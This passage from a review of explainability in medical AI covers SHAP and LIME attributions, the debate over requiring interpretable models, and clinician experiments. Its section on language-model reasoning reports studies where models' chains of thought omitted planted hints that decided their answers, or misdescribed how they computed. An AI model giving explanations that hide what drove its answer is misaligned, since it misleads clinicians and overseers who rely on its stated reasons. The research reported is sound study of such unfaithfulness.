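| High lactate alone | 15% |
| Low blood pressure alone | 10% |
| Both | 40% |

A patient with both signs has a risk of 40%, which is 35 percentage points above the starting 5%. How much of that rise we attribute to lactate depends on the order in which we add the signs. Lactate raises the risk from 5% to 15% if we add it first, and from 10% to 40% if we add it second. The Shapley method averages the results over every possible order.

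| Order | Lactate adds | Low blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 15 − 5 = 10 | 40 − 15 = 25 |
| Blood pressure first | 40 − 10 = 30 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Average | 20 | 15 |

Lactate receives 20 points of the 35-point rise and blood pressure receives 15. Alone, lactate would have added only 10 points and blood pressure only 5. The model adds the other 20 points because it rates the combination as especially dangerous, and the method splits them equally between the two signs. A nurse who sees "lactate +20, blood pressure +15" cannot tell that more than half of the rise depends on the two signs occurring together.

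For any number of inputs n, the share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs that does not include i, f is the model's output given only those inputs, and the sum covers every such set. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs it is always one half, as in the table.

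A model with thirty inputs has more than a billion combinations of them, so most versions of SHAP estimate the shares from a sample. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculated that explaining 137,778 mortality predictions this way would take about 300 hours. There is also no obvious way to run a model "without lactate", because the model expects a number for it. SHAP typically fills the gap with values from a background group of other patients, so the shares depend partly on who is in that group.

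The two attributions describe only the model. If only 12% of patients with both signs really had sepsis, the model's 40% would be badly wrong, but lactate would still receive 20 points and blood pressure 15, because the calculation uses only the model's own outputs. The attributions also don't show what is making the patient ill. Lactate commonly rises when the body is under severe strain, so it is more a consequence of sepsis than a cause, and a treatment that lowered lactate without touching the infection would lower the score without helping the patient. An order for a blood culture could also receive a large share of a sepsis score, although ordering the test doesn't make anyone ill. Cinà and colleagues point out that an explanation has a causal interpretation only if the model itself is causal, and most prediction models are not.

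### Fidelity, stability and disagreement

Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, tested explanations of a random forest on four health datasets and found that the version of SHAP designed for tree-based models reproduced the forest's scores exactly. This is only limited evidence of fidelity, because SHAP's shares add up to the score by design. In the sepsis example, giving all 35 points to lactate and none to blood pressure would give the same total.

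A more demanding test removes the inputs that an explanation ranks as important and checks whether the prediction changes. Fan and colleagues did this with six methods on hospital records, using three models to predict death, length of stay and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Three of the methods, including the well-known LIME, did worse than highlighting inputs at random in some of the nine pairings of model and task. SHAP always beat random highlighting, but it generally did worse than integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each input while moving from a neutral record to the patient's. This test is imperfect too, because removing inputs can create records unlike any in the model's training data.

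LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) builds a simple approximation of the model around one patient. According to *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), the software generates many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, obtains the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. The explanation consists of the weights in that sum, which need not add up to the prediction. The approximation may be poor where the model is highly nonlinear.

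In the invented sepsis model, SHAP and LIME can give different numbers for the same patient without either being wrong about the model. Suppose, for simplicity, that LIME compares the patient only with two versions of her, each with one sign removed. Without the high lactate, her risk drops from 40% to 10%, so lactate gets 30 points. Without the low blood pressure, it drops to 15%, so blood pressure gets 25. The total is 55, although the risk rose by only 35. SHAP divides the whole rise from the starting risk between the two signs, while LIME measures how the risk changes close to this patient. A doctor who sees "lactate 20" from SHAP on one screen and "lactate 30" from LIME on another will reasonably suspect a mistake.

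How much this matters in practice varies widely between studies. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, SHAP and LIME picked the same top three factors: the heart's pumping capacity, diabetes and age. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, their top five factors had between one and four in common, depending on the model and the stage of disease. Average overlap was lowest for logistic regression, the easiest of those models to read directly, so opacity can't be the whole cause of the disagreement. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* also included permutation importance, which scrambles one variable across all patients and measures the loss of accuracy. The highest correlation between any two of the three methods was 0.11, where 1 would mean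 identical rankings. Agreement is reassuring but does not prove fidelity, because SHAP and LIME both rely on altered records and may fail together where those records are unrealistic.

Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. LIME draws its altered copies of a patient's data at random, so two runs on the same patient can produce different explanations. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that adding 10% noise to medical images has reduced the stability of explanations by as much as 53%.

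The way a database stores a number can alter an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a model fixed and replaced exact ages with age bands. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of cases, but in 45% to 94% of cases SHAP's attribution changed substantially while the prediction stayed the same. The study shows that banding amounts to explaining the same model for a patient of a slightly different age, so these changes were not a malfunction in SHAP. LIME's attributions often changed no more after banding than they did between repeat runs, but only because the repeat runs varied so much. With either method, a reader who takes an attribution such as "age +8" as a fact about the patient would be misled.

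An explanation can be stable and still be wrong. For example, a program that attributed every alert to lactate would be perfectly stable. And if a model's output changes sharply when blood pressure falls by one unit, a faithful explanation must change sharply too.

### Reasons written by language models

Language models can write out their reasons in ordinary prose, which is easier to read than a heat map or a list of attributions. They usually do this in a chain of thought, a series of steps generated before the final answer. These steps are part of the model's output, and the calculation that produces the answer need not follow them, although they may look like a record of it.

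*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four criteria for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must matter, so that changing it could change the conclusion. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning. The chain must include every factor critical to the answer, and the steps must follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers traced how a model added 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined a rough estimate with a kind of lookup table, but when asked how it got the answer, it described the carrying method that children learn at school. Barez and colleagues also used a language model to classify recent papers that used chains of thought, and found that 14 of the 35 on medical AI relied on the chain as a true account of the model's reasoning.

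Several groups have tested medical reasoning by changing something and observing the effect. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model had to quote the passage of the question behind each step of its reasoning. When the researchers masked one quoted passage at a time and asked again, the answer changed only about 10% of the time. They also report that masking corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones. That comparison is weak, because each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

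*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) ran a similar test on six models and 150 questions. Removing a clinical concept that a model had cited as a key factor changed the answer 23% of the time (21% for correct answers and 40% for incorrect ones). The paper takes this difference as a sign that models reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

Overlapping evidence could explain much of this, so low figures on these tests are compatible with honest reasoning. If a patient has crushing chest pain, a heart tracing typical of a heart attack and a raised troponin (a blood marker of heart damage), a good doctor will diagnose a heart attack even if someone hides one of the three, and all three were still her reasons. Models also tend to get questions right when there is plenty of evidence, so correct answers should change less often after a deletion.

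Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, partly avoid this problem by checking the reasoning text as well as the answer. They edited clinical details in exam questions, for example by changing "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic". One model still discussed acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug. Across the 11 models whose reasoning was visible, neither the text nor the answer reflected the edit in 72.9% of cases. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the unchanged answers are less worrying than the reasoning text, which often left out a detail that a careful reader would at least mention. However, most of these models were small, and larger ones may do better.

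The clearest evidence that a model's explanation can omit a known influence on its answer comes from tests with planted hints. When Afolabi and colleagues added a line naming a wrong option as correct, the three commercial models chose it 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half of cases. A doctor who typed "I think this is a migraine" might likewise receive a confident argument for migraine, with no indication that her remark had determined the answer.

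Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful, since any short account of a large computation has to omit things. They tested mostly small models on general reasoning questions and found that other tests often rated chains that omitted the hint as faithful, in over half of cases for some models. When they sampled one model 16 times, the chance that at least one chain mentioned a hint attributed to a professor rose to nearly 90%. It stayed below 50% for the other two models they sampled, and repeated sampling barely increased mentions of hints hidden in formatting.

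The disagreement is partly about what "faithfulness" means, since Barez and colleagues count completeness as a condition of it and Zaman and Srivastava do not. For medicine, requiring completeness seems right when the missing factor decided the answer. A clinician usually reads one explanation, so she would miss the true reason if it appeared only in another of 16 attempts.

Some researchers now use language models to explain other models' predictions in prose. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) tests this on predictions for intensive care patients and compares the text with SHAP attributions. Prose is easier to read than a list of numbers, but it adds a second source of error, because the text may misstate attributions that may already misrepresent the model.

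Evaluators cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it more carefully. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a checklist can verify what a model states but not why it stated it, so evaluators have to intervene. A hospital can do this without access to the model's internals, for example by changing a potassium result in a test record or adding a colleague's mistaken opinion, then checking whether the recommendation and the stated reasons change together.

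## Whether high stakes require an interpretable model

Because post hoc explanations are so often unfaithful or unstable, some researchers conclude that hospitals should avoid opaque models altogether where a patient could come to serious harm. Their argument has three premises:

1. The output of a high-stakes AI health tool can seriously affect a patient.
2. Those who act on the output or undergo its consequences need reasons for it, so that they can catch errors, give informed consent and contest the decision.
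3. Only an inherently interpretable model supplies those reasons.

If all three premises are true, high-stakes tools must use inherently interpretable models. The first is true by definition, but it also supports the case against requiring them, because when a wrong output can kill, a requirement that makes wrong outputs more common can cause deaths. The dispute is over the other two premises and how much the requirement would reduce accuracy.

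### Drugs that nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London denies that medicine normally demands reasons of this kind. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works. London thinks patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor can say why. He warns that, without proof of offsetting benefits, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) quote this warning in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* but disagree with London.

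A plausible theory can even harm patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. They could have explained this theory to any patient who asked, but trials eventually showed that it was false.

The comparison with drugs is persuasive about consent. A patient can consent to lithium without knowing its mechanism if she knows the likely benefits, the risks and the alternatives. By the same standard, she can consent to care guided by an opaque tool if her doctor tells her how often it is wrong and what will happen if it flags her. Clinicians can also catch some errors without an explanation. Too much lithium is toxic, so they measure its level in the blood, which works without a theory of how the drug steadies mood. Likewise, a nurse who receives an unexplained sepsis alert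 can check it by examining the patient.

The comparison is much weaker when a patient wants to contest a decision. Suppose software refuses her a place in a treatment programme. She knows from the error rate that some refusals are mistaken, but she needs to know what counted against her to show that hers is one of them.

Software also differs from drugs in ways that affect safety. A lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, but the first version of Epic's sepsis model ranked patients much better in some health systems than in others. Cinà and colleagues add that medicine already requires users to understand some technologies better than others. For example, only specialists may operate radiography machines, because the operator must know enough about the device to control the ways it can fail.

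The comparison with drugs only supports using AI tools that developers have tested as thoroughly as drugs. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, noted that developers had brought most AI devices to the American market by showing that the devices were substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial.

### Reliability in place of reasons

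In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a doctor may believe a model's output, even if nobody can follow the calculation, when the process that produced it reliably gives correct results. She trusts a thermometer in much the same way, without knowing its physics. They call this theory computational reliabilism. Evidence of reliability includes tests against known cases, checks that small disturbances do not upset the results, the track record of similar systems and the judgement of experts.

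Reliability describes a process over many cases, but a doctor has to decide about one patient. For example, the specificity of Epic's second sepsis model was much lower for patients over 69 than it was overall. A doctor who knows this can allow for it, but only for groups that somebody thought to test. Durán and Jongsma themselves accept that a justified belief does not settle what to do. A reliable forecast that a patient will die within a month leaves open whether she would want another round of chemotherapy.

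In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar practical conclusion by a different argument. They argue that, for decisions about individual patients, current explanation methods are unlikely to create trust, show how the AI reached a decision or reduce bias, as people hope they will. They recommend rigorous validation instead, on data from inside and outside the setting where the model was built, and caution against making explainability a condition of clinical use.

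Validation can miss errors that a readable model would reveal. In the best-known example, American researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, a readable set of rules, learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma had died less often in the data because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra care saved many of them. A hospital that used the rule to send these patients home would have removed the care that lowered their risk. The researchers decided against the most accurate model, a neural network, because it might have learned the same pattern, or others like it, without anyone noticing.

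Testing the model on more patients would have confirmed the rule if those patients had also gone to intensive care. A trial in which the model decided who went home might have exposed the problem, but by harming patients. Cinà and colleagues argue more generally that explanations can help developers discard clinically implausible models before a trial begins.

A defender of opaque models can reply that the rule correctly predicted deaths under usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use that prediction to withdraw the care. This is fair, but the researchers noticed the problem only because they could read the rules. The case gives developers a strong reason to inspect a model before anyone uses it, but much less reason to require that a nurse be able to follow every calculation at the bedside.

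### The comparison with doctors

Some philosophers object that the second premise holds software to a stricter standard than doctors. Hatherley and colleagues quote John Zerilli and his co-authors, who observe that people are often mistaken about their own motives and reasoning, and hide this by inventing rationalisations. Hospitals let an experienced doctor start antibiotics when she says that a patient "looks septic", even though she may not know what she noticed. If a colleague presses her, she may name signs that played no part in her judgment.

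There are good reasons to treat software differently from doctors. Colleagues can question a doctor further, and she can lose her licence, but it is often unclear who is responsible for a tool's mistake. A flaw in a widely sold sepsis model also affects patients at hundreds of hospitals at once, whereas a doctor's blind spots affect only her own patients. A stricter standard for software can also be reasonable simply because developers can often meet it by choosing an interpretable model, while nobody can make a doctor's brain readable.

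Hatherley and colleagues think that the comparisons with drugs and doctors rule out a total ban on opaque tools but leave open whether interpretable ones are better. That seems right, because people accept a good deal of opacity in medicine only for lack of an alternative, which doesn't justify adding more when an alternative exists.

### False understanding

Critics of explanation methods provide much of the evidence for the argument's third premise, though they are often taken to oppose the whole argument. Babic and colleagues warn that a post hoc explanation may give a doctor "ersatz understanding", the false impression of having understood the model. They add that explanations can hinder an investigation after a patient is harmed. Many tools chain several opaque components together, so an investigator would have to piece together several partial, approximate accounts.

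Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and the most prominent advocate of interpretable models, agrees with nearly all of this but disagrees with Babic and Ghassemi about what to do next. They would keep the opaque model, stop requiring explanations and test the tool more thoroughly, while she would replace the model with an interpretable one.

Replacing a black-box model with an interpretable one does not solve every problem. In *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022) contrast two cases. If a heat map for a collapsed lung highlights the patient's shoulder, a doctor sees at once that something is wrong. If software predicts a high risk of suicide and gives "history of suicidality" as the reason, a psychiatrist cannot objectively confirm that this history is what matters in the patient's present state. McCradden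 and colleagues are discussing post hoc explanations, but the same problem applies to a simple points score that adds two points for a past attempt. The score's reasons would accurately reflect how it was calculated, but the psychiatrist still could not tell from them whether the prediction was right for this patient.

The third premise also fails as worded, because an opaque model can supply some true reasons. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' functional understanding (their grasp of how the system behaves) and help clinicians justify decisions they made with it. Babic and colleagues nearly concede this when they suggest, as an alternative to explanations, letting users change the inputs and see the new outputs. For example, a neonatologist and expectant parents might use a decision aid to see how different assumptions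 change the outlook for a very premature baby. If a doctor lowers the lactate value in a sepsis model and the alert disappears, she has learned something true about how the model treats this patient. But she learns only about the inputs she thinks to change, so she might never find an asthma rule.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for a person to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. The first Epic sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, a weighted sum that a statistician could easily have understood, but Epic treated it as proprietary. Some opacity in medicine is therefore a commercial choice. Rudin notes that companies that charge for each prediction could lose their profits if a simple public model did the same job, so the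 shortage of interpretable products does not show that they can't be built.

Her central argument against post hoc explanations is that an explanation that matched the opaque model perfectly could replace it, while any other explanation is sometimes wrong. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes one case in ten, and the user cannot tell which.

The dilemma holds for explanations that try to imitate the whole model, but not for narrower claims. "This patient would not have been flagged with a lactate of 1.8" can be entirely true of a model with millions of parameters, and nobody could use that sentence to replace the model. Rudin separately objects that narrow explanations leave out too much. Her example is an image classifier whose heat maps looked essentially the same whether they were supposed to show the evidence that a photograph contained a Siberian husky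 or the evidence that it contained a flute.

Readable models also make it easier for clinicians to combine a score with information the model lacks, which they often have to do. Explanations rarely help as much. Rudin's example is from the American courts, where judges used a secret risk score that left out the seriousness of the current charge, and many of them may not have known this. A nurse has the same problem if her patient had chemotherapy last week. If she can see that the sepsis score leaves out chemotherapy, she knows to worry more than the score alone would warrant. Otherwise she may count the chemotherapy twice or not at all. She could learn from a list of inputs whether the model used the information, but she needs the weights to judge how much difference it made.

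Rudin allows that some high-stakes applications might need an opaque model, but says she has not encountered any in her own work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) likewise rejects black boxes for high-stakes decisions "unless absolutely necessary". In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Thomas Grote (2023) compares explanation methods, reliabilism and interpretable design, and judges interpretable design the most promising. He is concerned with whether a model will work on new patients and whether clinicians can make good decisions with it. On all these views, whether an opaque model is necessary depends largely on how much less accurate an interpretable one would be.

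### How much accuracy interpretability costs

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. She argues that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well on carefully prepared data when the data are structured and the variables are meaningful, as in most health records. Her most detailed evidence is from outside medicine. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and the team improved performance far more by reading the results, finding faults in the data and trying again.

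Two medical comparisons from 2015 broadly support her. Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to pneumonia with a model that adds up risk curves for each variable and for some pairs of variables, so a doctor can inspect each curve. They also used it to predict which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Benjamin Letham, Rudin and colleagues used a short list of if-then rules to predict strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The table gives the ranking scores.

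| Prediction | Simple baseline | Newer interpretable model | Best opaque model compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 0.84 (logistic regression) | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Return to hospital in 30 days | 0.75 (logistic regression) | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Stroke within a year | 0.72 (score already used by doctors) | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the event above one who did not. In the stroke study, the opaque model ranked one or two more pairs correctly in every hundred. A hospital could reasonably accept that difference in order to use a list of rules that fits on a card.

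The choice of interpretable model also matters. Logistic regression did worse than the newer readable models on both of the tasks where Caruana and colleagues tried it. In the original pneumonia research it had done much worse than the neural network, with 0.77 against 0.86, so the researchers who chose it for safety gave up a lot of accuracy. They might not have had to with the models available twenty years later. The readmission model, however, used nearly 4,000 inputs. A doctor can read any one of its curves, but nobody can keep all of them in mind, so it is doubtful whether the model as a whole is interpretable.

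Many other comparisons are harder to interpret. Epic's second sepsis model ranks patients much better than the first, but its more complex algorithm was only one of several changes, so the whole gain should not be attributed to complexity.

Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a British tool for diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in adults that became more accurate when its designers added readable rules. A model trained on patient data was right about 85% of the time. With added rules based on national guidelines and interviews with an experienced clinician, the combined tool was 95% and 93.6% accurate in two clinical tests. This shows that medical knowledge can add accuracy as well as clarity, but it doesn't show that a readable model is more accurate than an opaque one, because the trained model was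 itself a decision tree. The combined tool also refers patients to a senior psychiatrist when the rules and the trained model disagree or the case looks complicated, which makes high accuracy easier to achieve.

Rudin's claim is less well supported for images and genetic data, where the inputs are numerous and individually mean little. Babic and colleagues expect that requiring explainable models would reduce accuracy there. Hatherley and colleagues report that Rudin and Joanna Radin cite several studies that built interpretability into image networks without significant loss of accuracy, so the loss may be smaller than critics assume. Requiring interpretability would clearly limit a therapy chatbot a great deal. Developers can build an interpretable one that selects prewritten replies by fixed rules, but it will not converse as freely as a language model.

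### From accuracy to benefit

Patients may do better with an interpretable model even when an opaque one is more accurate. Hatherley and colleagues argue that London assumes greater accuracy leads directly to better health, although a clinician has to interpret the output and act on it. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even after seeing it perform well. Experts and people who find the system opaque are especially prone to it.

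An invented example shows how little it might take to reverse the ranking. Suppose that an opaque model flags 80 of every 100 patients with sepsis and an interpretable one flags 76. If clinicians act on 60% of the opaque model's correct alerts, 48 patients get earlier treatment. The interpretable model does equally well if clinicians act on 63% of its correct alerts, and at 70% it helps 53 patients. In general, with s for the share of cases flagged and r for the share of correct alerts that clinicians act on, the interpretable model helps more patients when

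r(interpretable) ÷ r(opaque) > s(opaque) ÷ s(interpretable)

The formula leaves out false alarms. If explanations make clinicians more likely to act on every alert, correct or not, some of the gain disappears. Only experiments with clinicians can show whether explanations make them respond more to correct alerts in particular.

A randomised trial in Copenhagen showed that an accurate tool may make no difference in practice. Hildt describes software that monitored emergency calls and warned the dispatcher when the caller seemed to be describing a cardiac arrest. It detected more arrests than the dispatchers did, and sooner. Yet dispatchers who received its warnings did not identify significantly more arrests than those working without it, and they seem to have largely ignored the warnings.

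Hildt suspects that the lack of explanations played an essential part, but nobody has studied why the dispatchers held back. She also mentions poor training and the number of false alerts, which could have sent ambulances away from other patients. A dispatcher on an emergency call has seconds to decide, so an explanation would help only if the dispatcher could read it at a glance.

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that if clinicians will only use tools they can understand, designers have a reason to build such tools, even if the preference is mere prejudice. This is sensible advice for a company that wants hospitals to adopt its product soon. It is weaker as an ethical argument, because a hospital could try to change the prejudice through training, and clinicians may be just as happy with a tool that only seems understandable. Preferences also differ between groups. The same paper cites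 a study in which members of citizens' juries were less inclined to put interpretability before accuracy in health care than in other fields.

### Decisions that must be fair as well as correct

Babic and colleagues oppose a general requirement for explainability, but they make an exception when a tool allocates something scarce. They imagine software that predicts how badly patients' kidneys are damaged and uses the result to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. In such a case, they argue, the hospital should use an interpretable model from the start, with procedures and reasons fixed in advance, and may have to accept some loss of accuracy to keep the procedure fair.

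The exception is convincing because a patient who loses out may accept that the software is right 95% of the time and still ask why another patient came first. A readable rule can also be unfair, for example if it favours people who have attended more appointments, but patients and doctors can see the unfairness and argue about it. There must still be some limit on how much accuracy to give up for a readable rule, since each loss of accuracy also means that a machine goes to someone who needs it less.

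The same reasoning applies to coercion. If a hospital detains someone based on a relapse score, that person needs to know the grounds to be able to challenge them. An interpretable model matters less if the score only prompts a psychiatrist to visit, and the psychiatrist then gives her own reasons based on what she found.

### A requirement that varies with use

Hildt rejects a single answer for all tools. Besides the emergency call software and the ADHD tool, she considers a system for detecting early Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and an experimental program that advises on ethical dilemmas in treatment. The Alzheimer's researchers trained three networks, each more than 82% accurate, and used LIME to show which brain regions had influenced each one. These regions only partly overlapped. A doctor telling someone they are developing dementia would therefore struggle to say what the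 finding was based on, and Hildt thinks patients can be expected to ask for a convincing explanation of such a serious diagnosis.

The ethics program recommends whether to start, continue or withdraw a treatment. Its developers built it as a readable network of medical facts and moral concepts and trained it on 69 published cases. In testing, it agreed with ethicists 75% of the time. Hildt, who uses the program as an example, argues that a verdict of "morally wrong" without reasons would be unacceptable. Such a verdict is harder to validate than the drugs London discusses. Doctors can count how many patients recover on lithium, but no later event proves a moral recommendation correct, so users can judge it only by its reasons.

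Hildt also suggests that the need for explanations may fall once a tool has proved reliable and someone monitors it regularly, especially if the risk is low. This is risky for high-stakes tools, because staff used to a tool may be slow to notice a decline in its accuracy. She acknowledges that there is little evidence on how clinicians and patients use explanations in practice, and all four of her examples are experimental.

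Blackman's 2025 review of the arguments finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability. This distinction has some merit, since an autonomous tool has no clinician to catch its errors. But nobody reads the reasons for each dose an insulin pump delivers, however clear they are. The patient is protected because engineers can inspect the system beforehand, and a simple, readable limit on the dose can provide part of that protection even if the algorithm that calculates doses within the limit is opaque.

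High stakes therefore do not always require an interpretable model. People can check some outputs without knowing the reasons for them, and an opaque model can yield some true reasons. But developers of a high-stakes tool should make a serious attempt at an interpretable model, and a hospital should accept an opaque one only on evidence that it leaves patients better off in actual use than an interpretable one would. That will be hard to show for predictions from health records, where interpretable models are often only slightly less accurate, but it may be easier for scans. The requirement for an interpretable model becomes close to absolute when a tool rations treatment or provides the grounds for overriding a patient's wishes, and when no later outcome could reveal that it was wrong.

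## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Designers add explanations to medical AI largely because they hope clinicians will accept its correct outputs and reject its mistakes. Researchers have tested this by giving doctors and nurses AI advice with and without an explanation and comparing their decisions. In most of these experiments, the prediction changed clinicians' accuracy much more than the explanation did. Only a minority of researchers separately analyzed cases where the prediction was wrong.

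### Trust, confidence, agreement and accuracy

An explanation can affect a clinician in several ways, and researchers often measure the ones that matter least to patients. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude towards the tool, from reliance, which is how much the tool influences a decision. Confidence is how sure clinicians are of their own decisions. Agreement is how often those decisions match the tool's output, and accuracy is how often the decisions are correct.

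Explanations can make doctors more likely to accept a tool's output without improving their decisions. Suppose a tool classifies 100 scans as cancer or no cancer and gets 80 right. If an explanation makes a doctor more likely to accept whatever the tool reports, the doctor is also more likely to accept the 20 wrong classifications.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 60 | 72 |
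| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 12 | 4 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 76 |

With the explanation, the doctor's accuracy rises by four points, but the doctor also accepts 16 of the tool's 20 mistakes instead of 8. A researcher who measured only accuracy would miss this second effect. If another hospital uses the same tool on different patients and it is right only 60% of the time, a doctor there would make 69 correct decisions without the explanation and 62 with it. The accuracy of sepsis models has varied this much between hospitals, so average accuracy in one experiment is a poor guide to safety elsewhere.

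A better measure compares the model's accuracy with the clinician's on each case. Nicolson and colleagues count reliance as appropriate when the clinician follows the model where it is more accurate or ignores it where it is less accurate. Over-reliance means following a less accurate model, and under-reliance means ignoring a more accurate one.

### Sound and biased predictions

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the usual benchmark, a randomised experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023). The researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant read short descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary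 disease was to be the cause.

The clinicians first diagnosed two patients without help, and 73.0% of their diagnoses were correct. They then saw six patients, each with an AI prediction. Three of the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which areas of the X-ray had influenced the prediction.

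Predictions from the sound model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. Predictions from the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them. The heat maps should have revealed the bias, since for patients over 80 they highlighted signs such as low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Most clinicians evidently did not recognize it. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand what the explanation is communicating as well as the explanation itself.

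The heat maps may still have helped a little. With the biased models, clinicians who saw them did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the data are compatible with either a small harm or a benefit of five points. A similar experiment would need roughly 2,100 clinicians to distinguish an estimate of 2.3 points from zero, because precision grows only with the square root of the sample size.

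If these figures carried over to practice, the tool without heat maps would do more good than harm as long as fewer than about 20% of its predictions were biased in this way, since 2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) is 0.20. With heat maps, the limit would be about 33%. This seemingly useful margin rests on the same uncertain differences.

### Adding an explanation to a good prediction

Later researchers separated the effects of predictions and explanations by having the same clinicians work alone, then with a prediction, then with both. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to each grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons graded 82.5% of the scans correctly alone and 87.7% with the model's prediction. Adding an explanatory heat map raised accuracy to 88.5%, about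 seven more correct readings out of 875 than with the prediction alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

Jin and colleagues report that the model alone was 88.0% accurate, so the surgeons with both kinds of help did about as well as the software. To do clearly better, they would have had to catch its mistakes while keeping its correct answers, which explanations are supposed to make easier. Of the decisions that surgeons changed after seeing the heat maps, 31% changed for the worse, according to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026).

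Nicolson and colleagues tested a type of explanation that should be easier to interpret. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images, 65 in each of the study's three stages. The model compares parts of a new image with parts of its training images, so its explanation can show the clinician that, for example, this fetus looks like an earlier one at 30 weeks. The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone and 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate. Adding the explanation reduced the error to 14.3 days, but this further reduction was not statistically significant.

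Nicolson and colleagues also measured reliance by how far each clinician moved towards the model:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate)

A sonographer who first estimates 200 days, sees the model's estimate of 220 and settles on 213 has moved 65% of the way towards the model, which is a weight of 0.65. The average weight was 0.65 before explanations and 0.71 with them. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2%. Neither increase was significant. Clinicians more often ignored the model when its estimate was better than theirs than followed it when its estimate was worse. With explanations, the first mistake was more than twice as common as the second. The model alone was wrong by an average of 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would have done better to defer to it more often.

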